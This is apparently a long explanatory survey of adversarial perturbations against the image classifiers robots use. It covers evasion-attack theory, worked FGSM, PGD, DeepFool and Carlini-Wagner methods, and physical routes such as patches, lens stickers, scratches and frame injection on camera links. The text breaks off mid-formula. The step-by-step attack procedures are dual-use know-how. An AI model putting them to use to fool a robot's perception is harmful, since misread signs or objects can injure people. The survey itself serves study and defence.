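# Small adversarial perturbations against the image classifiers robots use to recognise objects and navigate

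## How small changes to an image can fool a robot's classifier

An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker computes to make a machine-learning model misclassify an image. The changed image is called an adversarial example. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes these changes as small but intentionally worst-case, unlike the blur, glare and sensor noise that cameras produce by accident. A person can usually still recognise a mug or stop sign in the altered image, but the model gives it a different label, often with high confidence.

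Robots use image classifiers to recognise objects, read signs and find their way. This section covers evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the input to a trained model without interfering with its training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes these from poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data or the model itself.

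### From pixels to class scores

A digital colour photograph is an array of numbers. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers often divide them by 255, so that 0 is dark and 1 is full brightness. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values.

Most classifiers in the early literature are convolutional neural networks. A convolutional layer consists of many small grids of weights, called filters. The layer slides each filter across the image, multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products to produce a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. The first layer of AlexNet, a network for classifying photographs, has 96 filters, each 11 pixels square and three colours deep, and moves them four pixels at a time. Negative results are set to zero, and the next layer applies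 its own filters to the maps. AlexNet's last layers reduce the image to 4,096 numbers. Numbers taken from a late layer are called deep features, and another classifier can use them as its input.

The final layer computes one score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss measures how bad the answer is. For a classifier, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 if it is 0.1.

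Training calculates, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. These values make up the gradient, and training shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Carried one step further back, the same calculation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which has 150,528 numbers, one for each value in the image. An evasion attacker keeps the weights fixed and shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. Transformer-based encoders such as CLIP also have pixel gradients, and many newer robots use them in place of convolutional networks, according to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

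### The budget and its two norms

Without a limit the problem is trivial, since an attacker could replace the mug with a picture of a shoe. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, written epsilon (ε), which is the largest change they allow. If x is the image, y its correct label and δ the perturbation, the attacker's task is to

maximise loss(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and every value of x + δ staying between 0 and 1.

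The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring size. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The same perturbation can have very different sizes in the two norms. If an attacker changes all 150,528 values by four brightness levels out of 255, the L-infinity norm is 4/255, or about 0.016. The L2 norm is √150,528 × 4/255, which is 388 × 0.0157, or about 6.1. An L2 budget of 1 spread evenly over the image changes each value by only two thirds of a level.

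The norms also allow different perturbations. An L2 budget of 6.1 covers every perturbation within the L-infinity budget of 4/255, but it also lets an attacker turn about 12 pixels from black to white and leave the rest alone, which the L-infinity budget forbids. Neither budget measures whether a person would notice the change.

### What the attacker wants and knows

An any-error attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a chosen-error attack needs a particular one, such as a stop sign read as a speed limit. Most papers call these untargeted and targeted attacks. *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (Melis, Demontis and colleagues, 2017), which attacks the object recogniser of the iCub humanoid robot, uses one expression for both: the score of a class k minus the highest score among all the other classes. For any error, k is the true class, and the attacker lowers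 the difference until it is negative. For a chosen error, k is the class the attacker wants, and the attacker raises the difference. Chosen-error attacks are generally harder because the image has to enter the region the classifier assigns to one particular class, not just leave the region of its own class.

A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can compute the gradient exactly. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. The white-box assumption is strong, but Vassilev and colleagues justify it as a test against the worst case. Black-box attackers have two main options. They can use repeated queries, typically fewer than 1,000 with recent methods, to estimate a useful direction in which to change the image, or they can train a substitute model, attack that, and hope the result also fools the original. Biggio and Roli (2017) argue in *Wild Patterns* that "black-box"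 overstates the attacker's ignorance, because anyone attacking an image classifier knows that the inputs are pixels and can guess roughly what the training pictures showed. But a person standing in front of a robot may see only how it moves, which is much less information than a list of class scores.

### The two papers of 2013

Attacks on learned filters are older than deep networks. Biggio and Roli date the first to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear filters by changing a few words. Two groups independently developed gradient-based attacks in 2013.

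In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues, who came from computer security, considered a model that sorts items into malicious and legitimate. They used gradient descent to push an item's "malicious" score as low as possible within a maximum distance of the original. In their image example, they altered a handwritten "3" until a simple linear classifier labelled it "7". The change was easy to see, since they allowed a total change of 5,000 grey levels across 784 pixels. Their main test was on malicious PDF files, where adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to get past a linear classifier. The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker knew neither the trained model nor its training data and built a substitute model from 100 sample files.

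While studying what deep networks learn, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image, measured by L2 norm, that would make a network give it a label of their choice. They coined the term "adversarial examples" for these altered images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For AlexNet, the root-mean-square change averaged 0.0065 over 64 examples on a 0 to 1 scale, which is less than two brightness levels out of 255. The network labelled all the altered images shown in the paper "ostrich".

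Random noise fools classifiers far less than computed perturbations do. A classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right under random noise heavy enough to make them hardly readable, while computed perturbations about one sixteenth as strong reduced their target networks' accuracy to 0%. Some perturbations also fooled a network they were not made for. In a test with two networks trained on separate halves of the digit data, perturbations made for one network caused the other to get 5.9% of the images wrong at their original strength of 0.06. When they were strengthened to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for random noise of the same strength. This transfer between models is why a substitute model is useful to an attacker.

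### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Three measures of accuracy are common in this field. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Certified accuracy is the share it classifies correctly with a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer.

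In a hypothetical test on 1,000 images, a model classifies 900 correctly, an attack makes it misclassify 400 of those, and a proof guarantees that 350 stay correct under any perturbation within the budget. Clean accuracy is 90%, robust accuracy 50% and certified accuracy 35%. The attack success rate is 400 out of 900, or 44%, because it counts only images the model classified correctly before the attack. The model's true robustness, the share of images it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget, is between 35% and 50%.

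Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robustness, because an attack may fail just because it is a poor one. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2013, Šrndić and Laskov's most aggressive strategy fooled a nonlinear malware detector on only 0.025% of malicious files, which the pair attributed to the detector's nonlinearity. They later evaded detectors of that kind with the gradient method. Similarly, in PDF tests by Biggio and colleagues, neural networks at first looked much harder to evade than other classifiers, but only because the score was nearly flat in places, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled. Adding a term that drew the search toward known legitimate files fixed this. Because of such cases, researchers now ask for adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence.

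Certified accuracy can underestimate robustness, because a proof can fail on an image that is in fact safe. In an early example, Szegedy and colleagues computed an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet can enlarge the difference between two inputs. The product of these limits bounds how much the whole network can enlarge it, and a small enough product would rule out adversarial examples. The eight limits they list range from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to about 790,000, which is far too large to guarantee anything useful. They noted that a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist.

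Testing classifiers at only one perturbation size can also mislead, because the model that is more accurate on unaltered images may lose its accuracy sooner as perturbations grow. Biggio and Roli therefore recommend plotting accuracy against the maximum perturbation allowed. Vassilev and colleagues highlight three types of defence: adversarial training, which trains a model on perturbed images that are recomputed against it as it learns, and two families of methods that yield proofs of robustness.

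### The path from scene to motors

In a laboratory attack, researchers usually feed the altered array straight to the network, but in a robot the array comes at the end of a long chain. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) describe the stages in *SoK*, a review of camera security in autonomous vehicles. Light from the scene passes through one or more lenses to a sensor covered by a mosaic of colour filters, so each sensor element typically records a single colour. A circuit converts the readings to digital values, often line by line, and sends them over a cable or circuit-board link. An image signal processor then fills in the missing colours, reduces noise, corrects tone, and often scales or crops the picture before the network receives it.

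Any of these steps may weaken or distort a fine perturbation. An attacker can also exploit them by targeting the camera's software together with the classifier. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) describes images that fool a classifier when one camera processes them, while the same classifier still answers correctly with other cameras. The attack had a success rate of 92% on raw images in experimental captures.

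Many robots run a detector, which labels each object and draws a box around it. A tracker then links the boxes from frame to frame, a planner computes a path or a grasp, and a controller turns the plan into motor commands. When the robot moves, its camera captures a different view. This is a closed loop, in which the system's actions change its next input, so errors can build up or be corrected. Li, Zheng and colleagues stress that perception errors can spread and grow through later stages. But a tracker that averages over many frames may discard a single wrong label, and an error rate measured on separate images is not enough to predict which will happen.

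### Three places where a perturbation can enter

Changing the scene requires no access to the robot. The attacker places a sticker, poster or object where the camera will capture it, or shines light there. The attacker can't control the distance, angle or lighting, and a change of one or two brightness levels rarely survives them. Attackers therefore tend to use a visible patch, which covers only one region but can be any colour. Melis and colleagues show how to compute one by fixing every pixel outside the sticker's area at its original value. A patch over 5% of a 224 by 224 image covers about 2,500 pixels, while turning 12 pixels from black to white uses up the L2 budget of 6.1. Robustness to faint noise over the whole image is therefore weak evidence of robustness to patches.

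An attacker can alter the light as it passes through a camera's lens. In *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Li, Schmidt and Kolter put a mostly translucent sticker over a lens and made classifiers report a chosen wrong class 49.6% of the time. A sticker cannot change with each frame, so it has to act as a universal perturbation, a single fixed change that causes errors on many different images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2016) had shown that such changes exist.

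He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* that a routine inspection would reveal an unfamiliar sheet on a lens, although the sticker's designers call it inconspicuous. They propose small scratches that look like wear and turn a bright light into a streak across the picture. On stored driving images, the scratches made models that estimate distance place vehicles up to 32% too near or 36% too far. Applying the sticker or the scratches requires a few minutes or more alone with the camera and affects only that camera, whereas a poster by the road affects every vehicle that passes. *GhostImage* (2020) describes an attack from further away, in which a projector creates a false stop sign out of reflections inside the lens.

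An attacker who can change pixel values after the camera captures an image has the precise control that laboratory attacks assume. This requires hardware inside the machine or first breaking into its software. The standard link between sensor and processor has neither encryption nor authentication, according to *Signing Right Away* (2025), and commercially available adapters can feed it any video. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026) points out that a device on that link can alter frames below the level where software checks run. Some vehicles instead send camera frames over an internal network, and *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) demonstrates a tool that inserts false frames there.

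Researchers disagree about how easy this is. *Signing Right Away* calls the threat practical. Kühr and colleagues applied a car-industry security standard to 35 attack papers and gave an attack on the sensor link their lowest risk rating, because it needed several experts, custom equipment and a position within 10 centimetres. The two assessments may concern different attacks, since playing a prepared video through a bought adapter is simpler than adding a computed change to live frames without delaying them.

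*Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (2025) describes the usual trade-off between digital changes, which can escape the human eye, and physical ones, which are easier to notice but can be easier to deploy. An attacker who can write to the camera stream does not need faint noise to stop a car, because they can insert a whole stop sign, as the network tool does. Hiding the change is useful only if somebody is checking the frames, such as an operator watching the video feed or an investigator reviewing the recordings after a crash.

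## Mathematical explanations of why small changes are enough

Researchers still disagree about why computed perturbations fool image classifiers when random noise of the same strength has little effect. Some attribute the difference to the arithmetic of inputs with many values, and others to patterns in the training data.

### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues begin with a linear classifier, which multiplies each of the n input values by a weight, adds up the products and takes the sign of the total as its answer. With weights w, a perturbation δ changes the score of an image x from w·x to w·x + w·δ. Under an L-infinity budget ε, the attacker does best by raising every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowering every value that has a negative weight by ε. All the products then push the same way, and the score moves by

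ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

If every weight has the same size m, this worst-case change is εmn. With random signs, most of the contributions cancel, and their sum averages zero with a typical size of about εm√n. The worst case is therefore √n times larger than the typical random effect, or about 388 times larger for the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image. To match a computed change of one brightness level, random noise would have to change each value by about 388 levels, which is more than the full range of 255.

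The ratio is largest when the weights are equal. It drops to about 310 if the weights follow a bell curve, and to 39 if only 1% of them are nonzero.

For a linear classifier, the attack finds exactly the worst perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Those images have only 784 pixels, so the advantage over random signs was at most a factor of 28. The budget was a quarter of the brightness range, which is a clearly visible change.

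The calculation gives how far the score moves, but the label changes only if the score crosses zero. The smallest sufficient L-infinity change is |w·x| divided by the sum of the absolute weights. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a perturbation of twice that size, which turns the score into its negative. Small changes are enough only where the score is small compared with the weights, and a high dimension does not guarantee this. If an image is enlarged by repeating each pixel four times, and the weights are copied to match, the original score and the most an attacker can change it both grow fourfold, so the attacker needs the same ε as before. Dimension helps explain why computed changes are more effective than random noise, but it is a weaker explanation of why classifiers are fragile. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) cites earlier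 work for a similar criticism, that sums over many inputs are neither necessary nor sufficient to explain adversarial images.

### From linear classifiers to deep networks

A deep network has no single list of weights, so Goodfellow and colleagues use the gradient of the loss instead. They move each pixel value by ε in the direction given by the gradient's sign. They argue that networks are vulnerable because designers build them to behave almost linearly so that they are easier to train.

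But a gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of an image. In a network that sets negative values to zero, the scores along a straight path form a chain of straight segments, with a bend wherever some unit switches on or off. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its perturbed version lay on different segments, and that the scores bent more in the attack direction than in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. That seems too strong, since scores can bend slightly many times and still rise steadily, which is enough for a one-step attack.

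Goodfellow and colleagues also point out that a deep network, unlike a linear classifier, can hold its score constant around each training image and still give different images different answers. A deep network's fragility therefore results from training and isn't inevitable.

Recent proofs cover networks before training. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, study convolutional networks with random weights that sort inputs into two classes. They show that, with high probability, three things hold:

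- The score at the input is no larger than some constant a.
- The gradient there has a length of at least C.
- The gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C.

An attacker who follows the gradient for that distance lowers the score by at least 2a/C × 2C/3 = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the answer flips. The distance does not grow with the size of the image, but the L2 length of an image with n values grows as √n, so the change shrinks as 1/√n relative to the image. A single gradient step is enough to find it.

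The proof requires a fixed number of layers, widths that do not grow much from layer to layer, and a smooth activation function, which excludes the common rule of setting negative values to zero. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers that rule and networks of any width, but Daniely and Mehalel note that the distance it proves is not optimal and that it gives no way of finding the perturbation. Together, the two results show that convolution alone does not protect a network and that a network can be vulnerable to small perturbations before training. They do not show how training changes that vulnerability, and a random network has no useful accuracy for an attack to reduce.

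### Boundaries that lie close to the data

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) attributes adversarial examples to the position of the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer changes. In a simplified example, two numbers describe each image. The number u is +1 for cups and −1 for bowls, while v is 0 in every training image. A classifier that uses u as its score has its boundary one unit away from every training image. The score u + 100v gives the same result on all of these images, but its boundary is tilted almost parallel to the data, so an attacker can reach it by changing v by 0.01.

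This explanation requires only that the training images hardly vary in some directions, so it can apply even when the number of dimensions is low. Photographs have many such directions because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values.

### Concentration of measure

A more pessimistic geometric argument applies to any classifier. On a sphere in many dimensions, most of the surface lies close to the equator, whichever way the equator runs. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. If the sphere has radius 1 in n dimensions, a single coordinate of a random point is typically about 1/√n. If a classifier's errors form a cap covering 1% of the surface, the cap therefore reaches down to about 2.33/√n above the equator, and the average point is only about that far from the cap. An isoperimetric inequality guarantees that a set of errors of the same size but another shape lies at least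 as close to the average point.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, applied this to an artificial task in which a network had to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the formula gives an average distance of about 0.10 to the nearest error. Reducing the error rate by a factor of 100,000, to one in 10 million, little more than doubles that distance, to 0.23.

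"Adversarial Spheres" describes a network trained on 50 million points to tell which of two concentric spheres a point came from. The network made no errors on 20 million test points, but an attack that kept each point on its own sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Because the altered points still belonged to their original class, the result counts against the idea that adversarial examples must lie outside the range of the data.

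The formula applies only when the network makes some errors. A simpler network whose form suited the task learned a perfect boundary from the same amount of data and had no adversarial examples. When trained on only a million points, this simpler network still made no errors on random test points, but most of its 500 coefficients were wrong and it had adversarial examples.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to images, which they treat as points in a cube with pixel values from 0 to 1. Their theorem concerns a class to which the classifier assigns at most half the cube. A random image of that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε, with a probability of at least

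1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

U is the class's highest density relative to an even spread over the cube. For an evenly spread class, U is 1, and a budget of ε = 1 gives a probability of 99.97%, whatever the number of pixels.

Real classes are far from evenly spread. If every value in a class of 224 × 224 images stays within half of its range, the class fits into a fraction 1/2^150,528 of the cube, so U is at least 2^150,528. The formula then gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 129, while two completely random images are only about 158 apart. For the L-infinity norm, the bound guarantees nothing at a budget of 4/255 even for an evenly spread class. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data, not its dimension, is the main cause of fragility.

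*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if the data occupy small parts of the input space, and that a stricter version of this condition guarantees that one exists. The paper constructs such a classifier for data lying exactly on a few flat, low-dimensional surfaces, though photographs may not meet this condition. Still, these results suggest that the concentration theorems are not a general proof that robust image classifiers are impossible.

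### Predictive but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that classifiers are fragile because they learn real patterns that people can't see. It defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if that number correlates with the correct label, and robust if some correlation remains after an attacker makes the most damaging change to each image within a set size limit. Ordinary training rewards every useful feature, whether or not it is robust, so a network learns faint textures along with ears and wheels.

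Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as cat and truck, each 32 pixels square. The researchers chose a new class at random for each training image, perturbed the image slightly until an existing network assigned it to that class, and gave it that label. A person might see a dog in a photograph labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on only these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It classified 63.3% of these correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The same procedure gave 87.9% on a version of the larger ImageNet collection with fewer classes.

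A stricter variant gave all images of a class the same wrong label, so that all dogs might be labelled as cats. The visible shapes then predicted the new labels during training, but a network that relied on those shapes would misclassify ordinary photographs. The new networks still scored 43.7% and 64.4%, compared with 95.3% and 96.6% for networks trained normally.

The account also explains why perturbations transfer, since separately trained networks can pick up the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. Perturbations made for the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

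Gabriel Goh found that the perturbations in the experiment also leak some visible, robust features of the new class into the images, which could account for part of the 63.3% accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but describe the effect as small. The leakage is less of a problem in the stricter variant, because the much stronger visible features of the original class point to the wrong answer.

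Preetum Nakkiran raised a different objection by constructing adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), which repeats the original experiment, calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed that adversarial examples could have other causes. Their experiment shows that fragile features exist and that networks use them, but it can't show what share of successful attacks depends on them.

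Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, consider the definition too broad because it admits any function. Their own test involves no attack, so nothing can leak. They sorted the 3,072 directions in CIFAR-10 by how much the photographs vary along them, and removed the 512 with the most variation. The remaining directions held about 2% of the variance, yet a standard network trained on them classified about 85% of test images correctly. Even the 1,024 directions with the least variation, which held 0.02% of the variance, were enough for 39% accuracy. The 16 directions with the most variation held 72% of the variance but gave only about 43% accuracy. This is good evidence that CIFAR-10 contains useful signals too faint to survive a small perturbation. A classifier's boundary can also tilt along directions of this kind.

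### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

If faint features help a classifier, it should lose accuracy when it stops using them. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a toy model in which this loss is unavoidable. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1. One strong value equals y in 95% of cases and −y in the rest. Another d weak values follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of ηy, where η is tiny.

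With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each weak value alone is almost useless for predicting the label, but their average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak value by 0.06 can move the mean to −0.03y, and the sign then matches the label only about 0.1% of the time. A shift of 0.06 barely changes the strong value, which is plus or minus 1.

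Neither a more sophisticated classifier nor more training data would solve this problem. After the attack, a typical example has a correct strong value and misleading weak ones, which makes it indistinguishable from a rare unaltered example of the other class whose strong value is wrong. A classifier can get those rare examples right only by relying on the weak values, and then it fails on the attacked ones, which are 19 times as common. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with an error rate of e on unaltered data has an accuracy of at most 19e under attack. A classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered data can therefore be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate at most 76%. Relying on the strong value alone gives 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

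*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) expresses the tension more generally by splitting the error under attack into two parts. The first is the error on unaltered images. The second, the boundary error, counts images that the model classifies correctly but that are close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across it. Training that reduces one part can increase the other.

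Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real images differ from the toy model. They measured the L-infinity distance between each image and the nearest image of another class. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between training images was 0.212, while the usual perturbation limit is 0.031. In the reduced ImageNet, the smallest distance was 0.180 after they excluded a few duplicates and very noisy images, while the usual limit is 0.005.

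If classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class is both accurate and robust to perturbations of size up to r. An image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. A perturbation of size r changes each distance by at most r, so the image's own class remains at least as near as the others. This argument does not apply to the toy model, because its classes overlap.

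The measurement offers limited reassurance. An L-infinity distance of 0.212 means only that at least one value differs by 54 brightness levels, which is true of almost any two photographs of different things. The nearest-class rule also requires knowing every image that belongs to each class. Yang and colleagues have good reason to reject the claim that accuracy and robustness must conflict on these datasets, but they prove that a classifier with both exists without showing how to learn it.

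Prach and Lampert show how large that gap can be. In their construction, all but one of the input values are +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination. The last value is tiny, and its sign gives the label. A classifier can reach perfect accuracy by reading the last value, but an attacker can erase that value with a tiny change. A classifier that used the rule instead would be perfectly robust, but the rule has no pattern, so no method can infer the labels of combinations missing from the training data. With 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, 23 input values are enough to keep any learning method's average robust accuracy below 51%, where guessing gives 50%, because the examples cover only about 1% of the roughly 4.2 million combinations.

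Photographs are much more regular than an arbitrary rule, but Prach and Lampert still found that doubling the training data reliably raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about five percentage points. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, also describes problems in which a robust classifier exists and the data are sufficient to identify it, but no algorithm from a broad family can find it efficiently. The accuracy lost through adversarial training in practice may therefore reflect limited data and methods more than any law about images.

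### How much of image space a class fills

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli give a geometric explanation based on all the images a network would classify as, for example, a cat, including images no camera would take. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network assigned the image to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. They repeated this many times and measured how many directions the resulting images spread into, using a formula that gives k if the images vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others.

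The images that a standard ImageNet network assigns to a single class extend in over 130,000 of 150,528 directions, while photographs of a single class spread into about 20. When the image encoder CLIP was tested with a similarity threshold, the count was more than 135,000, and it was about as high for a prompt of meaningless letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". If a class extends in nearly every direction, some part of it is likely to be close to any image. In the researchers' simplified model, each direction that a class does not fill adds about 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random image. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, the expected squared distance falls from about 500 for a class with few dimensions to about 50 for one that fills them all.

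Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional classes had higher robust accuracy, as the account predicts. Even in the most robust networks, the dimension of the classes was far from that of natural images. This changes the earlier conclusion about the concentration theorems, which fail because real classes are narrow, since the classes a network learns are not.

The causal claim is harder to establish. Random noise already spreads in every direction, and in a fragile network a small change to it is enough to reach high confidence. The collected images would then keep most of the noise's spread, so their measured dimension may partly reflect fragility itself. The simplified model also uses a larger distance than the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows. Its squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, while a budget of 8/255 allows at most about 1.7.

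### What the theorems leave open for a particular robot

None of these results can be used to calculate the smallest perturbation that would fool a given robot. A household robot sees a few rooms from a limited range of heights, in long runs of nearly identical frames, and nobody knows the density of such images in pixel space. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018), which itself proves limits on robustness, acknowledges that such limits have been proved only for specific distributions, which do not include those that generate images. Zhao also doubts that high-dimensional geometry alone explains practical attacks.

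The optimistic results need the same caution, because Yang and colleagues measured curated images, almost all of which clearly show one thing. A robot may see a cup and a bowl from across a room, half hidden and only a few pixels wide. Its developers could repeat the distance measurement on their own recordings, but a wide separation between classes would show only that a robust classifier is possible, not that the robot's classifier is robust.

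Most of the theorems also assume the attacker can choose a new perturbation for each image and write it directly into the pixel array, which a sticker on the lens does not allow. They cover attacks that succeed if the network makes any error, but for a robot arm it matters whether the network mistakes a knife for a fork or for a sponge. Assessing physical attacks and specific errors requires measurements on the network the robot runs, such as the shift that Melis and colleagues recorded in the deep features of iCub's network.

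## Attack experiments on stored photographs

Most evidence about adversarial perturbations comes from attacks on stored image files. The usual collections are CIFAR-10, the full 1,000-class version of ImageNet, and MNIST, which holds small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

### One step along the gradient

A classifier with four inputs is small enough to attack by hand. Suppose it computes the score w·x − 1.1, with weights w = (2, −1, 3, −2), and labels an image "mug" if the score is positive and "bowl" if it is negative. The image x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5) scores 1.2 − 0.4 + 1.5 − 1.0 − 1.1 = 0.2, so it is labelled "mug".

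The attacker subtracts 0.03 from each value with a positive weight and adds 0.03 to each value with a negative weight. The image becomes (0.57, 0.43, 0.47, 0.53), and the score becomes 1.14 − 0.43 + 1.41 − 1.06 − 1.1 = −0.04, which means "bowl". Of the 16 ways to move every value up or down by 0.03, only this one changes the answer.

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced along with their linear explanation, does the same to a deep network:

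x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of loss(x, y) with respect to x).

In the four-value example, the loss rises as the score falls, so the gradient has the opposite sign to w, and the formula gives the change just described. To make the classifier output a particular wrong class, the attacker computes the loss for that class and subtracts the sign of the gradient instead of adding it. Both versions compute the gradient only once.

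The best-known adversarial example comes from this method. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues altered an ImageNet photograph of a panda so that GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, labelled it a gibbon. They changed each pixel value by at most 0.007 on the network's input scale, which corresponds to one brightness level out of 255. The panda was a single picture, and they measured error rates on smaller images with much larger changes. On MNIST, with changes of up to a quarter of the brightness range, a deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

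### Many small steps

A deep network's gradient changes as the image changes, so one long step can overshoot the most damaging point. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe it as repeating the update

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(gradient of loss(xₜ, y))),

where α is the step size and Π stands for projection, which brings the image back within the budget. For an L-infinity budget, the attack runs as follows:

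1. Start at a random point within the budget.
2. Move every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value is now more than ε from its original, set it back to that limit. If it is below 0 or above 1, set it to 0 or 1.
4. Compute the gradient at the new image and repeat.
5. After a fixed number of steps, restart from another random point, and keep the most damaging result.

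For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of eight brightness levels and up to 20 steps of two levels each. Four steps are enough to reach the edge of the budget from the original image, and the attack uses the rest to search within the budget for an image on which the classifier does worse.

This search may not find the worst perturbation. To see how far it might fall short, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended at very different perturbations, almost at right angles to each other, but with nearly the same loss. The researchers conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better.

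### The smallest sufficient change

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for a change that causes an error without exceeding a fixed size. Other attacks search for the smallest change to each image that causes an error, and the size of that change measures the classifier's robustness on that image.

For a linear classifier, the smallest L2 change that brings the score to zero is −w multiplied by the score and divided by the squared length of w. In the four-value example that is −(0.2/18) × w, or about (−0.022, 0.011, −0.033, 0.022), with an L2 norm of 0.047. The smallest L-infinity change that does so has a norm equal to the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, which is 0.2/8 = 0.025. The attacker has to go slightly further in either case, because a score of exactly zero is only on the boundary between the classes.

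*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) extends this to deep networks. Its algorithm treats the network as linear around the current image. For every other class, it estimates the distance to the boundary with that class by dividing the gap between that class's score and the original class's score by the length of the difference between their gradients. It moves the image to the nearest estimated boundary, recomputes the gradients there, and repeats until the label changes. It then enlarges the total perturbation by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary.

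On ImageNet photographs, DeepFool's average perturbation for GoogLeNet had an L2 norm 0.19% of the image's own. The fast gradient sign method needed 4.7% to fool the network on 90% of images. Relying on the faster method would therefore have overestimated the distance to the nearest error by a factor of about 25. DeepFool also gives only an upper limit on that distance, because it moves toward the class that appears nearest at each step and can miss a shorter route.

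Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed a slower attack for chosen errors. If t is the class the attacker wants, the L2 version minimises

‖δ‖² + c × max(highest score among the other classes − score of t, 0).

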